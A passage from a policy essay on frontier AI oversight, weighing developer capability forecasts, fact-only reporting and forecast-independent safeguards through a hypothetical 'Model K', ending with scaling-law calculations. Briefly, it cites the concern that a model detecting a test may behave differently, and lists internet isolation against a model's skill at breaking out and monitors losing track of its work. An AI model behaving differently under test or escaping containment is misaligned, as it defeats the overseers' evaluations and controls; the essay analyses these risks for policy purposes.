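- **Training timeline:** the number of operations, and a schedule for pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
- **Checkpoint capability estimates:** the scores that the developer expects at various points in training, each with a tolerance range.
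- **Safety measures:** frequent tests during training, and precautions that include a safety buffer. The developer must have these in place when training starts.
- **Site certification and security:** data centres secure enough for the expected model, rated by how powerful an attacker they could resist.

The Board examines the checkpoint estimates most closely, because the expected capabilities determine how much safety and security the run needs. The developer has to support these estimates with data and arguments, for example from scaling laws or earlier models. The Board can demand more information, inspect sites and bring in outside experts. If it still can't confirm that the developer's arguments are reasonable, it will probably reject the application. It may accept wide ranges in the estimates for a very new kind of model, as long as the developer adjusts them during training.

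Once the Board is satisfied, the regulator issues a Training Authorization, and the developer tests the model at each checkpoint. An unfinished model's clumsy answers can mask its abilities, so the developer first fine-tunes it or uses other methods to bring them out. If a result falls above or below the tolerance range, the developer must revise its later estimates. Salvador recognises that the developer may be unable to explain the unexpected result. The developer can regain the Board's confidence if its revised estimates prove correct, or if it shows that the new abilities are not a serious concern.

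If the revised estimates point to a much more capable model, the developer must increase safety and security. The Board can stop training in extreme cases, such as when a model already matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is expected to improve substantially. It can also stop the run if it would probably have rejected the original application had it known the new estimates. Salvador expects developers to avoid forecasting too high, because they would have to pay for unnecessary safeguards, or too low, because they would risk a pause in training.

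All this would take time, which Salvador considers another hard problem. The US Food and Drug Administration took a median of 11 months to review a new drug in 2022, down from 32.5 months in 1980, but Model K's developer wants to begin training less than two months after it applies. A closer comparison might be the agency's check of a planned drug trial, which takes up to 30 days.

### Model K's application

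Suppose the developer of Model K applies in January. In its first draft, the developer predicts that the finished model will solve 70% of the programming test, give or take 4 points. The developer's own policy requires stronger security to be ready before a model reaches 75%. The top of the predicted range is 74%, so the developer proposes to train Model K with its existing security.

The Board asks for the forecasts for the developer's previous model, finds they were wrong by as much as 7 points, and rejects the narrow range. The developer widens it to 8 points either way, which raises the top to 78%, and the application now has to include stronger security. Salvador would want that security in place on 1 March. Suppose instead that the Board makes an exception and allows the developer until 8 July, because none of the estimates up to that date is close to 75%.

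| Date of test | Planned compute used | Predicted score | Tolerance range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April | 30% | 30% | 24–36% | 33% |
| 26 May | 60% | 45% | 38–52% | 61% |
| 8 July | 90% | 62% | 54–70% | Not yet known |
| September, finished model | 100% | 70% | 62–78% | Not yet known |

In May, the model scores 9 points above the top of the forecast range and 16 points above the central prediction, so the developer has to revise its estimates for July and September. It could simply add 16 points to each, which gives 78% in July and 86% in September.

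The developer might argue that this is too high, because each extra point gets harder to gain as a score approaches 100%. It had predicted odds of 45 to 55 that the model would solve a problem, and the result was 61 to 39, about 1.9 times as high. It could instead multiply its later predicted odds by the same factor, which gives 76% in July and 82% in September.

The two methods give different answers on whether Model K will reach the 85% threshold. But both put its score above 75% by 8 July, when the stronger security is due, and it could pass 75% sooner if it exceeds the estimates again. The Board can therefore act without deciding which method is right. It tells the developer to finish the security work by mid-June, or pause training until the work is done.

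Without the January forecast, the May result might not have worried anyone, because 61% is well below 75%. But the forecast was 45%, so the result gives officials a warning six weeks before the security deadline. An official could have learned something from the rise between April and May alone, but the January figures also show what the developer assumed when it planned its security, and therefore which part of the plan is out of date.

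### From notice to approval

Salvador accepts that a government might start by requiring approval only for releases, and require it before training once models become more attractive to thieves. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes a more gradual route to required approval before training. Developers would first have to notify the government of large planned training runs. As models became more capable and dangerous, developers would also have to submit a risk assessment before each run. Eventually they might need a regulator's approval for the run, as is already required for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

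The forecast would be part of the risk assessment, which Belfield compares to the safety case for a nuclear power plant, a structured argument that the plant is acceptably safe. The developer would give evidence of the capabilities and risks it expected, describe its security and explain how it planned to test the model. Independent assessors could comment on the developer's case or carry out the assessment themselves.

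These steps make up the first of four phases in Belfield's plan. The others cover stricter security, audits of data centres and, finally, approval before release. He would enforce the rules by preventing any company that refused oversight from accumulating enough chips for a large training run. This depends on large runs continuing to need huge clusters. Belfield says his proposals would make much less sense if scaling laws began to fail, or if better algorithms or training spread over many sites made such clusters unnecessary.

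Salvador's full design would let the regulator reject a run because of the first forecast a developer files, whereas under Belfield's route developers could file forecasts for years before anyone had that power. Officials could compare those forecasts with the results and learn how much to trust each developer. But if a developer planned a very dangerous model during those years, the government would know about it and have no power to refuse it. Belfield does not say what level of ability should move a government from one step to the next.

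### Forecasts without a licence

Much of the benefit comes from advance notice alone. Testers can plan their autumn work, and a security agency can offer to help protect the cluster, once they know Model K's dates, location and expected capability. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to the government and to other developers, with advice from independent experts, so that policymakers can write better-targeted rules.

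Other uses need some legal power, but less than the power to license. Belfield's cross-check works best if officials can require answers when the figures don't match. To check a reported score, they need to see the developer's records. To bring forward Model K's security deadline, they need the power to order safeguards. Only two of the Board's decisions, refusing to let a run start and stopping one partway, require the power to forbid training.

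Developers might prefer informal briefings. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry association, suggests that a developer could voluntarily brief the government about a new capability or early test results, on terms useful to both sides. Such a conversation could be franker than a formal filing. But the developer chooses the subject and the timing, and there may be no dated prediction to compare with the result. Voluntary pre-release reviews in the United States have a similar weakness. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results or name the participating companies.

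The strongest version without licensing comes from combining these proposals. Salvador himself recommends that any system of oversight consider checkpoint estimates, whether the company or the regulator runs it. The law could require three things of a developer:

- At least a month before training, it files its dates, compute and data, along with predicted scores and tolerance ranges for several checkpoints.
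- It tests the model at each checkpoint and promptly reports any result outside the range, with revised estimates.
- It answers officials' questions and lets them inspect its records.

Officials would have no power to refuse or stop the run. For Model K, they would get the forecast by 1 February and hear about the surprising result at the end of May. They could then warn the developer that its security would be late, offer help and start preparing their own defences. If the weights were stolen in July, officials would have a record of what the developer knew in May.

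This version would still need a way to catch false reports. Salvador thinks a regulator could detect a secret training run fairly easily, because few data centres are large enough for one. He is less sure about fraudulent test results, and cites Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut their emissions during laboratory tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests placing outside evaluators inside the developer. They could check whether it was keeping to promised limits on compute or to capability-based checkpoints. They could also compare the filed scores with the originals.

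Supporters of filing disagree about whether it should be compulsory. Mulani and Whittlestone warned that mandatory or duplicated requests might lead developers to share less information, or worse information, and that developers might avoid tests that could reveal risks. They therefore suggested a voluntary scheme run by a single office, with promises about how the government would use the reports and perhaps some protection from liability. But a developer could leave a voluntary scheme just before its most worrying training run.

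Salvador would consider even compulsory filing too weak. He argues that disclosure alone gives officials no power to enforce anything, and recommends at least considering a point at which the developer needs approval, even if officials don't verify its records. In the Model K example, a developer that didn't need approval could read the officials' warning in May and keep training with its old security until July.

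## The case for reporting only plans and test results

A government can want early information about Model K without wanting the developer's prediction of how capable the model will be. On this view, developers should report what they have done, measured or decided, such as the chips they have bought, the compute they have budgeted and their existing models' test scores. If the government also wants a capability forecast, it should make one itself or ask neutral experts.

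Reports limited to plans and test results would still give most governments new information. No broad American law requires developers to tell the public about alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* Almost everything outsiders know about how far companies have automated their own research comes from what CSET's *When AI Builds AI* calls "patchy, voluntary releases".

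### What an inspector can check

Suppose that in January the developer of Model K files a compute budget of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a predicted score of 70% on the programming test. To check the budget, an inspector can visit the data centre, count the 100,000 chips and read the electricity contracts. These checks would expose a plan that needs chips the developer doesn't have, though they wouldn't prove that the developer will carry out the plan. Until the test in September, the inspector can check the predicted score only by examining the reasoning behind it.

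Misreporting would be harder to penalize in forecasts than in plans. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, with approved auditors to help detect it. A regulator could use purchase records to prove that a chip count was false. But if a model scored 85% after a forecast of 70%, the low forecast could be an honest mistake, so the regulator would have to show that the developer believed something else or had been careless.

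*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, applies the same test to reports about current work. Developers would report figures on how much of their research and development AI systems carry out. An auditor would have to be able to check the main figures, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of the results that a human examines. Developers' own estimates, such as the hours researchers would have needed to do the same work, would only supplement these figures.

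Suppose AI agents at Model K's developer produced 40,000 pieces of code and analysis in one quarter, and staff reviewed 2,000 of them. An auditor can count both and confirm that staff reviewed 5%. But if the developer says the agents saved 60,000 hours, the auditor has to rely on someone's guess about how long people would have taken to do the work.

Facts can also be hard to establish. If an engineer writes one instruction and an agent then runs 300 experiments, a regulator has to decide how much of that work was autonomous, and the blueprint leaves such measurement rules to the regulator. Deciding what to test or forecast is similarly difficult. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended reviewing developers instead of individual models, because today's systems get their abilities from a combination of model, scaffolding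 and computing power.

### Burden and official discretion

Belfield argued that filing would be a small burden because companies already hold the information. That may be true of writing down the forecast, but a developer might then have to defend it. In the Model K example, the Board rejected the developer's first tolerance range, and the wider range led to a demand for stronger security. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether the range should have been 4 points or 8, so the officials had a good deal of discretion, much more than they would have had over a chip count.

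In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose a government database of advanced models designed to limit both burden and discretion. It would collect only necessary information, most of which developers already have, and would include no licensing requirements or mandatory standards.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would give officials more power but tie it to criteria in law. In an emergency, senior officials could order a developer to halt development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A January forecast that Model K has a 20% chance of being able to break into well-defended systems in September would probably not meet that standard. The group claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents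 releases based on unspecified criteria, which gives it a current reason to worry about discretion.

Officials can still have great power over a developer whose filing leaves out forecasts. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 10 November 2026, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to their models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, release would then generally depend on whether the developer carried out the agency's recommendations.

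A law could also have officials collect forecasts but forbid them to restrict a developer because of the forecasts. Similarly, under the blueprint, no developer faces a penalty just for making a truthful disclosure in a filing. The worry about discretion is therefore a better argument against basing licenses on forecasts than against collecting them.

### Forecasts made by the government

Model K's developer knows its own models best, but a government that receives reports from every large developer has more cases to learn from. It can also apply one test and one method to every case, which would avoid the problem in the European Code of Practice, where each company defines its own tiers. McKernon and colleagues expect a registry to make forecasts of future models more accurate and to help officials use scaling laws to estimate when and where AI will affect society most.

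Suppose the registry shows that models trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP solved about 30% of the programming test, and models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP solved about 50%. An official who extended this pattern would predict 70% for Model K, as the developer did, without asking for the developer's prediction. If a rival then reported a plan to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the official could make a first estimate for it too.

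The official's estimate would be wrong if the developer had changed its methods. If a new kind of reinforcement learning added 10 points to the scores of small trial models, the developer would raise its forecast for Model K, but the official, who knows only the compute, would still estimate 70%. This is a serious gap, because the Institute for Progress, an American think-tank, considers reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers a key driver of recent progress. In its August 2026 recommendations, the institute says that outsiders still poorly understand the effects of this training.

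The developer could close part of the gap by reporting the results of the small trials, which the official could use to revise the estimate. These are test results, so reporting them fits the view that developers should report only facts.

Someone in the government would still have to do the forecasting. The Institute for Progress says policymakers are poorly equipped to forecast the pace of AI research automation. It wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for AI expertise and testing, at least $84 million a year. It has previously recommended a staff of 184, some of whom would work inside the leading companies. It also wants companies to publish more, so that outside experts can publish their own projections. Expert panels could also provide forecasts.

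### What five proposals would collect

None of the five proposals in the table below would have developers report a predicted score or the probability that a planned model will cross a threshold. They differ in how early the government would learn about a model.

One of them, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, deals with capabilities that somebody has already found and that could serve both attack and defence, such as finding flaws in software. Developers and independent researchers would send evidence to a government coordinator, who would pass the important reports to agencies that can prepare defences. The earliest such report on Model K could be based on a checkpoint from its training.

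Americans for Responsible Innovation followed its August blueprint with a second proposal in October, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, 2026). Major developers would have to disclose whether and how extensively they use their own AI to develop new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). The August blueprint details how such filings could work, borrowing from the rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges, which report every quarter and promptly after important events.

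| Proposal | What developers would report | When | Who would receive it | Anything about expected capabilities or uses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* | Current and upcoming training runs (design, compute, data, objectives and methods); uses; test results; incidents and near misses; evidence of dangerous abilities; safeguards | Left open | Government; other participating developers and independent experts see only risks, harms and safeguards | Yes: expected uses and tasks |
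| McKernon and colleagues | The developer's details; whether the model is open-source; its size, design and functions; compute, data and hardware; security; test results; monitoring after release | Before public release, with a check or update twice a year | National government | No |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Evidence of abilities that could threaten or protect public safety | After someone finds them | Government coordinator, then defence-relevant agencies | No |
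| Institute for Progress | The science of AI progress, including scaling laws; AI's skill at research tasks; each company's use of AI in research; risk management and incidents; the principles that models should follow | No fixed schedule for most of it | Mostly the public | No, but the data would help others to forecast |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (August blueprint) | Computing power used for autonomous research; human review of the results; major changes in automation | Every quarter, and within four business days after discovering a major change | Federal regulator, in confidence | No |

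*Responsible Reporting* comes closest to asking for a forecast. It would have developers describe the tasks they expect a model to perform and, for cyber skills, whether they intend it for attack or defence. But a model's intended use is different from its abilities. The developer of Model K could truthfully report that it planned a model for office work while privately believing there was a 20% chance that the model could break into well-defended systems.

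The proposal would also give developers reasons to stay in a voluntary scheme. They could pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith. They would lose access to other companies' safety reports if they stopped contributing their own. A developer might still leave if a model were worth more to it than the deposit and the reports.

The Institute for Progress proposal would give a forecaster the richest data. Companies would publish how much of their progress came from pretraining, post-training, better algorithms and better data, as well as the gap in ability between their internal and public models. But the institute opposes a legal duty to disclose this, and supports legislation only on risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the principles that guide models' behaviour. It also accepts that some breakthroughs may be too sensitive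 to publish. A forecaster might therefore lack data about a new method when it mattered most.

### Whether reporting before training protects large companies

A duty that applies before training could also make it harder for new companies to compete. Suppose that lawyers, auditors and secure records cost a developer $2 million. That is 0.4% of a $500 million training budget, but 10% of a $20 million one. Large companies can also afford to lobby regulators, who might then write rules that favor those companies, which critics call regulatory capture.

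The Institute for Progress raises a version of this concern in its criteria for AI policy. It wants governments to avoid "a new regulatory apparatus likely to be misused", such as by "concentrating power within a small set of companies". The warning is about policy on research automation in general rather than reports before training in particular. It would apply most strongly to a duty that could stop a company from training at all.

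Supporters of reporting can reply that small companies would be exempt. Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover only developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, so the company with the $20 million budget would have nothing to file. McKernon and colleagues would set the threshold for their registry above the models that existed in September 2024, and would let developers limit detailed entries to their most capable models.

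But better methods may let a company build a dangerous model below these limits, so the blueprint calls for regular reviews of the compute threshold. Lowering both limits would cover more of these models, but it would also bring in smaller companies and strengthen the objection.

A duty to report is also much less of a barrier than a duty to get permission, because a company can send its figures and start training the same day. If a government asks for something before training, facts are probably fairer to newcomers than forecasts. The Board judged Model K's tolerance range by the developer's past errors. A new company can report its chips as easily as any other, but it has no record of past forecasts, so officials might demand a wider range and more expensive safeguards.

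### From facts to a warning

The main weakness of this view is that officials can't anticipate a dangerous capability from facts about compute and chips unless someone turns those facts into a forecast. In January, officials might know Model K's budget, its dates and the scores of earlier models, but nobody can tell from those figures alone whether the model will be able to break into well-defended systems.

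The evidence on research automation is open to interpretation. According to the Institute for Progress, Anthropic's tests suggest that its Mythos models set a new, faster trend in capabilities, but independent tests by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. METR's simple forecasting model suggests that AI will be able to do over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032, but the Institute for Progress thinks even full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress. If quarterly filings showed the share of computing power used for autonomous research rising from 10% to 25% and then 50%, officials would still have to decide what that meant for the next model.

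Choosing which facts to collect also involves a forecast. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants special filings on research automation because it thinks such automation could make AI advance faster than regulators can update their standards. If it expected rapid progress to come from something else, it would presumably ask for different figures.

Most of the proposals would also deliver the important facts too late or not at all. In the earlier example, Model K scored 61% at its May checkpoint instead of the expected 45%. A registry entry might not arrive until shortly before the public release in November. The coordinator for dual-use capabilities would hear about the result only if someone considered it evidence of a dangerous ability, and a programming score of 61% might not qualify. The blueprint's quarterly filings would cover how the developer did its research but not Model K's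 interim scores.

To get the same warning in May without the developer's forecast, the government would need checkpoint results for Model K and its own estimate of what they should be. It could base the estimate on checkpoints from other companies' models, if developers had to report those too. This would take more data than any of the five proposals clearly requires, as well as staff who could analyse it within weeks.

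A less burdensome option is for officials to request a developer's existing internal forecasts without requiring new ones. If the developer has already predicted that a model will score 70% on a test, to plan its budget or security, the existence of that prediction is a fact. An inspector can't check in advance whether the prediction is right, but can check whether it appears in the developer's planning documents. Developers might respond by no longer writing forecasts down, much as *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* warns that a duty to disclose safety tests could deter some developers from testing rigorously.

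## The case for requiring safeguards whatever the forecast says

Model K's developer planned the model's security around its January forecast, which had proved too low by May. A government could avoid this problem by requiring security on 1 March that is strong enough even for a much more capable model than the developer expected. People who favour this approach think predictions are too weak a basis for deciding which safeguards a training run needs. Some expect that developers can build safeguards this strong. Others doubt it and conclude that the most ambitious runs should not go ahead yet.

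### MIRI's argument

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, told the Commerce Department that no method could reliably determine a system's capabilities before training, or even rule capabilities out afterwards (MIRI, 2024). In March 2024 the department was collecting views on whether developers should make their models' weights public.

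MIRI noted that new abilities had sometimes appeared unexpectedly as models grew, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called predicting them a "fun guessing game". Users had also got better results from finished models through better prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning, and the size of these gains was hard to predict. Tests covered only a tiny fraction of what a model might do, and a model that detected a test might behave differently.

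Anthropic and OpenAI already had policies that tied security to capability levels. MIRI worried that a new model could "overshoot" the security its developer had prepared. MIRI wanted developers to understand a powerful model's likely capabilities before training it, well enough to have security in place that would prevent a catastrophe. But it also said there was no principled way to predict capabilities. Together, these positions imply that developers should not yet train some models, although MIRI did not specify which. It thought 2024's models were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, so the limit would have applied to later ones.

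MIRI wanted regulators to be able to change compute thresholds quickly and to base them on forecasts of the technology, because it estimated that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halved about every eight months. At that rate, by December 2026 a developer would need only about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below even the European threshold, to train a model that would have taken 10²⁶ in March 2024. Such forecasts would help to decide which developers the rules cover, but would not exempt any of those developers from safeguards.

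Altman's remark is weak evidence because it gives no measure of how wrong developers' predictions have been. The point about later improvements is stronger, because Model K's developer can't know in January what scaffolding someone will invent the following year.

### How a safety case works

If a developer can't rely on a forecast, it needs another way to show that a training run is acceptably safe. One candidate is a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Belfield compared his risk assessment before training to a safety case. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other industries have since adopted them.

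Suppose Model K's developer claims that criminals won't be able to steal the model's weights during training. Its evidence is that a hired team spent a month trying to steal them and failed. The developer also has to argue that this evidence supports the claim, for example by showing that the team had the skills and resources of a real criminal group. An inspector could then accept the test result but challenge the argument, perhaps because criminals could bribe an employee and the hired team was not allowed to try. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for AI safety cases because it leaves out this step, using evidence alone to support a claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks.

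Feakins and colleagues also object that AI researchers mostly use safety cases to decide whether to release a finished model. Aircraft engineers make a plane safe through many decisions during its design, and test flights are only part of their argument that it is safe. An AI developer who worked this way would start its safety case before training. It might ask whether to use a new design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to follow. They also warn of "paper safety", where a developer writes the safety case to justify a decision it has already made.

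### OpenAI's proposal for reinforcement-learning runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation earlier, before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because the new complexity that emerges at each level of AI capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

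This is close to MIRI's reason for doubting forecasts, but OpenAI's conclusion is more permissive. OpenAI would let a run continue with less documentation than a full safety case while the company works on a better framework. MIRI wanted developers to answer questions about a model's full capabilities "with scientific rigor" before anyone could be confident that the model was safe.

Two weeks earlier, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman had said that the industry's older safety policies focused mainly on releasing finished models. He said OpenAI now writes safety cases before frontier reinforcement-learning runs that it expects to raise a model's capabilities meaningfully. Its staff therefore have to forecast a run's effect on capabilities to decide whether it needs a safety case. The wording of 28 September doesn't require this forecast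 because it covers every frontier run.

A safety case for reinforcement learning is also easier to write than one for pretraining, because the developer already has a model to test. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that Altman nevertheless told the United Nations Security Council in September that, before any training, developers should have a strong case that the system would remain under human control.

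### The calls for mandatory limits

On 30 November 2026, company leaders asked for legal limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow down so that risk prevention could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines his five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable.

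The proposed speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, according to the Axios column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases.

A waiting period doesn't depend on a forecast. If Model K is finished on 1 September, its developer can't use it to build the next model until 31 October, or 30 November with the longer wait, however capable it turns out to be. That would give testers far longer than the 24 hours for which Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of its internal coding agents. But the wait would not protect Model K's weights while the model is being trained.

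Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. Its CEO, Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the delay.

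OpenAI published its own essay the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, had already stated OpenAI's support for mandatory national regulation and shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

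From the White House, David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because of its fixed costs and said it would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. Lehane had anticipated part of this objection by proposing that frontier rules cover only a handful of well-resourced companies. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify.

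Sacks had made a different argument in September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI build the most advanced models, so they could slow progress without anyone's permission, and that their liability for damage caused by their products already gave them a commercial reason to be careful. Both companies have since delayed some training, which supports his claim that they can slow down. But OpenAI says it often makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause hurt its competitive position. Voluntary restraint by two companies also stops working once a third catches up.

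According to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, Trump's June order offers no legal basis for Amodei's plan because it bars officials from turning its voluntary framework into mandatory licensing. Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that careful management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, and calls even the best standards Anthropic sets "woefully inadequate".

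### How a forecast returns as an assumption

A developer can't design safeguards without assuming how capable the model will be, because a safeguard that holds against a weak model may fail against a strong one. A safety case therefore rests on that assumption, and the reviewer has to decide whether to accept it. Some safeguards depend on the assumption more than others.

| Safeguard for Model K | What someone has to assume or decide about the model |
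|---|---|
| A wait before it helps to build the next model | Whether it counts as a frontier model, which tests can help to settle after training |
| Guards, staff vetting and limits on copying the weights | How valuable the weights will be, and therefore how powerful a thief might try to take them |
| Isolation from the internet during training | How good the model will be at breaking out |
| Monitoring of its work | Whether the monitors will still be able to understand what it is doing |

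OpenAI's proposal for capability thresholds has the same difficulty. OpenAI considers perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for them. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A model that gives each correct piece a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better predictions lower the figure. If *L* is the model's average prediction error, in the units developers usually use, perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. An error of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, and an error of 1.8 gives about 6.0.

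Scaling laws usually predict the error that perplexity measures, so a developer could forecast when a planned model would cross a perplexity threshold. But OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Someone would have to predict how a perplexity of 6.0 relates to people's ability to monitor the models. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model new skills without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

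### Whether an upper bound is easier to defend

Supporters of safety cases can reply that a developer only needs to know how capable a model might be at most. Suppose that Model K's developer keeps its central forecast of 70% on the programming test but designs its security for a model that scores 90%. If its forecasting errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 points, the score has only about a 22% chance of landing within 2 points of the forecast, but about a 99.8% chance of staying below 90%.

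This approach would have helped in May, when the developer raised its estimate for September to 82% or 86%, depending on the method. Both figures are above the top of the original forecast range but below the 90% bound. The security would already have been in place, so nobody would have had to rush it or pause training.

However, the 99.8% depends on the bell curve, which may describe ordinary errors well but rare surprises badly. Suppose that in one run out of twenty, a new training method works far better than expected, and the model then has a 30% chance of scoring above 90%. The overall chance of exceeding the bound would be about 1.7%, eight times as high as before. Nearly nine-tenths of that risk comes from the rare case, about which the developer has the least data. A bound is therefore easier to defend than a best estimate only if the developer can say something credible about surprises.

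A developer can most easily set an upper bound on a model's score when the run makes a small change to a model it has already tested. In the example, Model K's score rose from 33% to 61% between the April and May tests, while the developer used 30% of the planned compute. If the developer had stopped to test after every 10%, the same gain would have come in steps of about 9 points. It could then have set a new bound before each step, perhaps 20 points above the latest score, and continued only if its safeguards would hold at that bound. This requires more interruptions, but each bound covers days or weeks of training instead of months. The method suits OpenAI's proposal for reinforcement learning better than it suits a January decision about a whole pretraining run.

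Like a predicted score, a bound is of little use once the test can no longer measure gains. A bound that holds for Model K in September may also no longer hold the next spring if someone has given the model better tools. The developer would have to state which tools and further training the bound covers, and write a new safety case when either changes.

MIRI's argument challenges upper bounds more directly, because setting one means ruling out every ability above it, and MIRI claimed that nobody could reliably do that even for a finished model. If MIRI is right, the developer can't safely assume that the model lacks a dangerous ability, so it has to either show that its safeguards would hold against a model with that ability or not train the model.

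### When the forecast makes no difference

Sometimes the right decision is the same across a wide range of forecasts. Suppose that, if Model K can break into well-defended systems, there is a 20% chance that thieves will steal its weights under the old security and cause $1 billion of damage. Stronger security would prevent this and cost $10 million. If *f* is the probability that the model gains the ability, the stronger security saves $200 million × *f* on average, so it is worth buying whenever *f* is above 5%. The developer's forecast was 20%, but a government would require the same security at 10% or 40%, so it loses little by making the security compulsory for every run of this size.

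The forecast matters more for an expensive safeguard. If postponing the run by six months would prevent the same theft but cost $100 million, the delay is worthwhile only when *f* is above 50%, so a forecast of 20% would not justify it. That threshold falls as the potential damage rises. If the theft could cause $10 billion of damage, the delay is worthwhile at any probability above 5%. MIRI considers human extinction a possible outcome, and with a loss that large, even a very small probability would justify an expensive delay.

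## Whether scaling data can predict a planned model's capabilities

Developers can predict a planned model's average error on text by training a series of small models, fitting a scaling law to the results and extrapolating to the size of the planned run. This method is less reliable for predicting what a government wants to know, such as how many hacking tasks the model will complete, and it can miss much of what the model gains after pretraining. MIRI made a stronger claim when it told the Commerce Department that nobody had a principled way to predict what a model would be able to do.

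### Predicting the error

A language model processes text in tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Researchers measure its error, or loss, by how little probability it gave to the token that came next.

The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (another name for weights), and fitted this law to the results:

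L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the predicted loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the error that even an ideal model would make, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The fitted value was 1.69.
- A/Nᵃ is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters. The fitted values were A = 406.4 and a = 0.34.
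- B/Dᵇ is the extra error from training on a limited amount of text. The fitted values were B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, was too large for its budget. They used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their formula for loss gives a lower value for Chinchilla (1.94) than for Gopher (1.99), and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

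Model K's budget of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 2.1 trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.78 for Model K and 1.82 for a model with a tenth of the compute and the same ratio of tokens to parameters. In the earlier example, the programming score was forecast to rise from 50% to 70% with the same tenfold increase in compute, so a gain of 20 points would accompany a fall of only about 0.04 in the loss. These figures are illustrative, because Model K's budget is 850 times Chinchilla's and the formula's constants depend on the training text and methods used in 2022.

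Extending a scaling law that far is risky even for predicting the loss. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had concluded, mostly from much smaller models, that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. Their methods also give increasingly different results at large sizes. One implies that a trillion parameters is the best size for a budget of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while the formula above implies a budget of 5.7 × 10²⁶.

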